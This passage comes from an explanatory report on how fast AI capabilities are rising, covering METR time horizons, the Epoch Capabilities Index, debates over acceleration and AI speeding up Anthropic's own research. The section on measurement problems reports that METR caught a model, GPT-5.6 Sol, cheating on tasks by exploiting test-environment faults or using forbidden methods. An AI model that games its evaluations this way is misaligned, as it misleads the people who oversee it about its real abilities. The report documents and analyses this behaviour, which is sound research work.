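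The same thing happens with whole models. Epoch AI's combined ability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen linearly since late 2024, while the length of tasks that models can handle has grown exponentially.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same type of transformer every year with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because its advantage grows with scale, even though nobody has improved the algorithm. Its efficiency relative to a simpler transformer stays at about double, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

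### "Far exceeding" earlier technology

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, first posted in February 2026, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues write that AI is growing exponentially in several ways at once, "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement". They compare doubling times for AI's technical performance, research and investment with Moore's law. Training compute doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and the length of the tasks that models complete doubles every seven months. They conclude from the task-length figure that AI becomes "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years.

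O'Neill and colleagues' arithmetic is right, since doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, but their conclusion treats task length as though it were capability itself. They warn that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Investment and training compute are inputs, and most of the growth in compute comes from spending, whereas Moore's law describes improvement in the technology itself. They also compare AI only with Moore's law, a pace few technologies have matched, although the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster. The falling price of a given level of AI performance supports their claim better than the doubling times they emphasize.

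Critics of such comparisons reply that growth driven by rising spending can slow when spending slows. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a cost of $1 billion today would reach about $43 billion in three years and more than $500 billion in five. Epoch AI points out that leading AI companies can expand their computing power faster than the world total only while their share of it is growing. Total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production enough to sustain these companies' growth would take dramatic economic changes.

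Some of this slowing has begun. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile, and frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, and better hardware design can get more work out of the same raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue to 2030.

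If spending on AI stopped rising, AI would keep improving, but more slowly. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI risk, combines growth in spending, hardware and algorithms into "effective computing power". Using Epoch AI's latest figures and assuming a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective computing power grows about 16-fold a year. If spending stayed flat, it would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Because measured ability tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, AI would then improve at a little over half its present pace. Progress would slow further if algorithmic gains depend on scale as much as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, unless AI did enough of the research to compensate.

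### Which versions of the claim hold

The claim that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies is best supported for cost. The price of achieving a given AI test result has been falling faster than the long-run cost of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. AI also improves faster than most technologies, since even the threefold yearly gain from better methods alone is far above the usual historical rate. However, that gain may not be a record, because its confidence interval includes the average rate for DNA sequencing.

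AI hardware is not improving at a record rate, since the cost of transistors fell faster for decades. The two AI trends that AI Impacts examined also show no sudden leap like those of the telegraph and nuclear weapons. Training compute has grown extraordinarily fast, but the historical data here cover what technologies cost rather than what their developers spent, so they cannot show whether the growth in AI's inputs is unprecedented.

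The comparison most relevant to human control is whether AI's abilities are growing faster than those of any earlier technology. Nobody can answer this yet, because there is no common unit for measuring the abilities of a language model and an aeroplane.

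## Measuring how fast AI capabilities are rising

Comparing language models with one another is easier, and researchers have two scales that fit models released years apart. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one. On both scales, models have improved faster since 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. But most of METR's original tasks are now too easy for the best models, so its estimates for 2026 are much rougher than its earlier ones.

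### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. These people know less about the task's background than an employee would, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

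AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects a model to a program that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, runs it six times on each task, and checks the runs for cheating. For each model, it fits a curve relating success to the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic, or S-shaped, curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever β is.

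Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points. The model's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is one hour. Real results scatter around the curve, so METR picks the values of h and β that fit them best.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

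### One score from many tests

METR needs a human time for every task. The ECI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, using a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

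Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and α = 4, the formula predicts that GPT-4 scores 17% and GPT-5 scores 93%. For a second invented benchmark with difficulty 3 and the same α, it predicts 0.4% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-5. If a newer model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, its ability must be 3. The newer model can then be compared with GPT-4 on the same scale, even though GPT-4 could do almost nothing on that benchmark.

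A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The results have no natural unit, so Epoch AI rescales them for its published index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

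The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability score. This formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's current estimates of 3.5 and 214. It also means that the time horizon grows exponentially when C rises linearly. If C rises by 0.55 a year, the time horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling every four months.

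A single number for overall ability doesn't show which tasks each model is better at. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on one that involves images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate while most models score near zero on them.

### The trend and the latest figures

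METR's first data set covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and showed the time horizon doubling every 196 days, or about seven months. In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days with the larger set (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), compared with 165 days with the original set. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days with the larger set.

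The time horizon grows 6.9-fold a year if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. AI would take almost two years to go from week-long tasks to ten-week tasks at the original seven-month doubling time, but about 14 months at the 131-day one. Part of the difference between METR's two versions comes from the choice of tasks rather than newer models. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend between them.

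METR's estimates with the 1.1 tasks run as follows.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
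| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | METR's estimate: May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Even people who track AI capabilities professionally have underestimated how fast they are rising. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was estimated to have a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but that her forecasts for software engineering now look much too conservative.

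For a further update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, the time horizon to which Cotra gave a one-in-five chance for the end of the year.

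### Whether progress has sped up

A short run of fast growth can come from luck or one unusually good model. To test for a real change of pace, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve only because it fits past data.

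Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once, in 2024, or is still increasing. Continued acceleration would bring dangerous capabilities much sooner.

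The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused recent training on work under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

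The three measures that show progress accelerating focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models extensively on both because a computer can check the answers. AI may have improved more slowly at tasks where nobody can check the answers quickly. As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier also covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

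For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They show signs of improvement here too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

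### Too few hard tasks, and too much cheating

An ordinary benchmark becomes useless when every good model scores close to the maximum. On MMLU, a quiz covering subjects from history to law, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. METR's suite fails when it can no longer be used to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That estimate requires tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Once a model passes nearly every task, a 15-hour horizon would produce much the same results as a 60-hour one.

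METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite. The longest tasks in it take people about 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other times are estimates. In an interview quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight hours or 20. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a month of work costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

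Cheating does even more damage to the estimates. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours);
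- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating (13 to 11,400 hours);
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

None of these is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which METR did not observe, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for something other than the skill being tested. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This is a reasonable guess, but because it relies partly on the trend, METR can't use the model as evidence that the trend has continued.

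Evaluators have tried several ways around the problem. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, all of them difficult. Forecasters have instead estimated time horizons from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point increase. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, applied a similar method to Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that a relationship found among weaker models also holds among stronger ones, an assumption that longer tasks would test.

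METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't use human completion times, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI agent and people would make the same improvement for the same money. The agent usually achieves more with smaller budgets, and people with larger ones. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

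### Objections to the METR graph

METR's chart of time horizons has had an unusual influence on how people think about AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes three main criticisms of its methods. First, the tasks are unlike real work, which METR acknowledges. They seldom involve other people, the environment doesn't change, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Second, solutions to about a third of the tasks in the largest part of the suite are public, so models may have memorized some of them. Third, for 97 of its tasks, METR used 286 timings of successful human attempts, or about three per task, mostly from people it found through its staff's professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, which could have encouraged them to work slowly, though it also offered bonuses for speed.

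The complaint about human timings casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on how fast they grow. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the horizon would still double just as often. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for guessed times, failed human attempts and the small number of timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, an error that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given task length by about five months.

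The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then take a typical person longer than METR measured. Recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Memorized solutions would affect the trend only if newer models had memorized more of them, which is possible, because they train on more text.

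In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the 50% standard a low bar because unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. He also points out that the graph covers only software. METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

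How much reliability matters depends on the danger. With β = 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. A company could not let such a model run a power station. But someone who uses AI to break into a computer network can try many times and may need only one success, so the relevant horizon is the one at 50% success or even lower.

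AI-written code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to use. METR asked maintainers of open-source software projects to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers would have rejected about half. METR adds that the agents might do better with more careful prompting or human feedback. If maintainers rejected half of a model's successes at every task length, its success rate could never rise above 50%, and it would have no 50% time horizon.

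A deeper objection is that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the premise that human time measures difficulty flawed. The statistician Fithian (2026) tested that premise on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

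This makes the recent acceleration look larger. By Lee's rounded figures, AI took 21 months to go from four-minute tasks (GPT-4) to 40-minute tasks (OpenAI's o1, in December 2024), mostly through the easy range. It then took 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase, through the range where longer tasks really are harder.

### Whether the gains from reasoning would run out

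In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the leading models' time horizons and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was in June 2025.

They also gave a reason to expect this. In their model, a time horizon is the product of two technologies:

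h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where "base" is the ability that comes from training on text, "reasoning" is what training to reason adds, and the two γ's are constants. Each technology follows its own S-curve. As the first levels off, the second takes over, and their product can look like one smooth exponential until the second levels off too. Fitted to METR's data, the base curve began to slow in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would begin to slow in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, progress would then flatten.

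Ge and colleagues presented their forecast as a plausible alternative, not a refutation. They warned that their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they tested it on the same data they had fitted it to.

The simple S-curve has failed because models have passed the ceiling it implies. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Estimates available to the researchers put the leading models' horizons at about 100 minutes in June 2025, so the curve should level off at roughly three to four hours. Opus 4.5 had probably passed that in November 2025, and the lower bound of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is above five hours.

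The two-part model remained plausible for longer because its forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, but later evidence counts against it. In the model, the reasoning part could add no more than about one more doubling after its inflection point in June 2026. METR's November update shows the time horizon still doubling every 3.6 months and reaching a working week. That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends on new tasks whose human completion times METR mostly estimated, but a plateau would still have been hard to miss.

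OpenAI has since published figures on how well its models predict unseen text before any training in reasoning. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, this ability barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Ge and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that base models had stalled and that progress was coming from reasoning, at least at OpenAI. They were wrong to expect the stall to last. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this pattern is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

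### Success at paid work

OpenAI also tracks how often AI agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. These tasks are real paid work, with the background and loose ends that METR's tasks leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

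These figures are much lower than METR's results would suggest. A model that completes week-long tasks half the time should nearly always manage a three-hour one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon for real work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolating METR's chart through the ECI gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected, so the gap is widening.

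Part of the gap comes from how people define a task's length. METR measures how long a task takes people who are new to the project. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes three hours at OpenAI could be much longer on METR's scale. Researchers also give agents some tasks that are ambiguous or impossible, and Naam's 16-minute figure includes an allowance for these.

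A rough calculation reconciles OpenAI's doubled success rate with Naam's slow growth. It uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two ranges and fits METR's curve to the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve is flatter in October. Agents had become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable on short ones. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, though the October figure matches Naam's.

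On these numbers, AI's 50% horizon for real research work started about 18 times lower than its horizon on METR's tests and is growing almost as fast. If the research horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2028.

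## How much AI is speeding up its own development

AI will reach superintelligence sooner if it speeds up the research that produces better AI. A better model writes code and runs experiments for the people designing its successor, so the successor arrives earlier and helps them even more. Extrapolating from years when AI gave researchers little help would then overstate the time left to secure human control. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up this research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Whether progress will keep accelerating is much less certain.

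*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some writers apply "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that helps to improve itself, and others only to one that has fully automated its own improvement. Anthropic has not reached full automation. Its staff told METR that AI mostly assists people, though METR saw signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. A doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't prove that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the company was still expanding.

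### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

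The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of METR's team thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

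METR also estimates that Anthropic's benchmark results improved as much in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If the index used to rise by ten points a year, it would have gained 20 points over those two years and about 19 in the year that followed. As a rule of thumb, a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, so in a year a one-hour horizon would grow to four hours at the old pace and about 14 hours at the new one. A capability threshold that was six years away at the old pace would be three years away at the new one.

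METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing quickly and contributing to progress before October 2025, so it could explain the change of pace only if its growth had sped up enough. METR could check this because it had Anthropic's training compute figures. It had thought an acceleration of this size was unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute.

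METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of computers for training or experiments, or of ways to improve algorithms. It found no significant ones, but it says it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

### How firm the twofold figure is

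The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

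The newest models, however, support the view that the change is lasting. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that the figure rose when METR added models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October. Several later models continue the steeper line, which makes it harder to attribute the whole change to one unusually good model, Claude Mythos, than it would be with public models alone.

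The AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers is less reassuring for dangers such as hacking. A computer can check whether an attempt to break into a network has succeeded, so hacking ability could rise at the faster pace even if skill at strategic planning does not.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where the removals affected its conclusions, and it says the public must rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this limitation in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going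 faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

The public also learned of the acceleration late. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which the company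 did not declare met until November.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and this research compute is separate from the compute that trains the final model. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

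software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain. If research compute stays the same, doubling labour raises progress by only 46%.

This dispute is partly about definitions. If AI's help made the extra computers worth buying, one could fairly credit AI with their effect too. But the distinction between AI's help and extra compute matters to anyone who wants to slow AI development. If much of the acceleration comes from research compute, limiting that compute would reduce it even if researchers kept their AI assistants. Tadepalli favours regulation of this kind.

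Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in May because it had few respondents and coarse answer options, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

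METR has good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could not get a reliable result. Many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks on which they most wanted it, so the remaining tasks were those where AI helped least.

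Even an accurate report of individual productivity would not show how much faster a whole company works. Suppose a project takes ten days, five at a desk and five waiting for experiments to run. A researcher who does the desk work 12 times as fast finishes the project in about 5.4 days, only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. AI can also change which projects people try. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now test many more ideas.

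Measures of output don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have still more than doubled what each researcher achieves, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. That assumption is doubtful, since AI can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with him.

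According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with a doubled pace, because a model can save researchers time by quickly programming and running the experiments they choose, even if it cannot choose good ones. Brinsa reports that staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training, so this limit may not last.

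### When progress would keep accelerating

Economists describe the feedback with a model of how ideas build on one another. Let S be the level of AI software, for example how much ability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b),

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the software gets better. If R stays the same, growth slows as S rises.

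Once AI does the research, R rises as software improves, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Suppose that R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(a−b), so growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If a is 0.7, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1 and the tenth 3.4. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under six years instead of the ten they would take at a constant growth rate. If a is 0.3, the second doubling takes 13.8 months, the third 15.8 and the tenth almost 42, so the same improvement takes about 20 years.

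In the first case, the equation makes S infinite within eight years. No real technology can do that, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration earlier. In the second case, AI research still benefits from AI. R and the growth rate both jump when a company first adopts AI assistants, but the gain fades as improvements get harder to find. A sudden doubling of pace such as Anthropic's could therefore be the start of either case.

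### Tasks AI cannot do, and computers for experiments

The simple model assumes that AI can do all research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Tadepalli, divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply the output of the human researchers by at most

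(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With the paper's value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

Companies would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get near the second limit. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two kinds of progress at once. AI must become able to do more of the tasks, because otherwise the remaining human work limits the pace. It must also need less computing power to run, because otherwise the same computers have to cover more tasks and do less of each.

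Progress is also limited by the computing time that experiments need. If labour and experiments combine into research effort as in Greenblatt's formula, and the company cannot add research compute, effort rises only in proportion to S^0.55. In the accelerating case above, this lowers the effective value of a from 0.7 to 0.385, which is below b, so progress slows down instead.

Nobody knows whether experiments are this hard to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far research labour can substitute for experimental compute. They also cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, so companies have a lot of other computing capacity they could use more efficiently. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This is slower, because factories have to make the chips, and it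 would not count as self-sustaining under a definition that holds compute fixed.

Acceleration could also come in spurts. AI may be best at improving the parts of AI development where a computer can quickly check the result, such as the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. After such easy gains, progress would slow again unless AI had also learned to improve the harder parts, though a spurt could still take AI across a capability threshold.

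### Comparing the estimates

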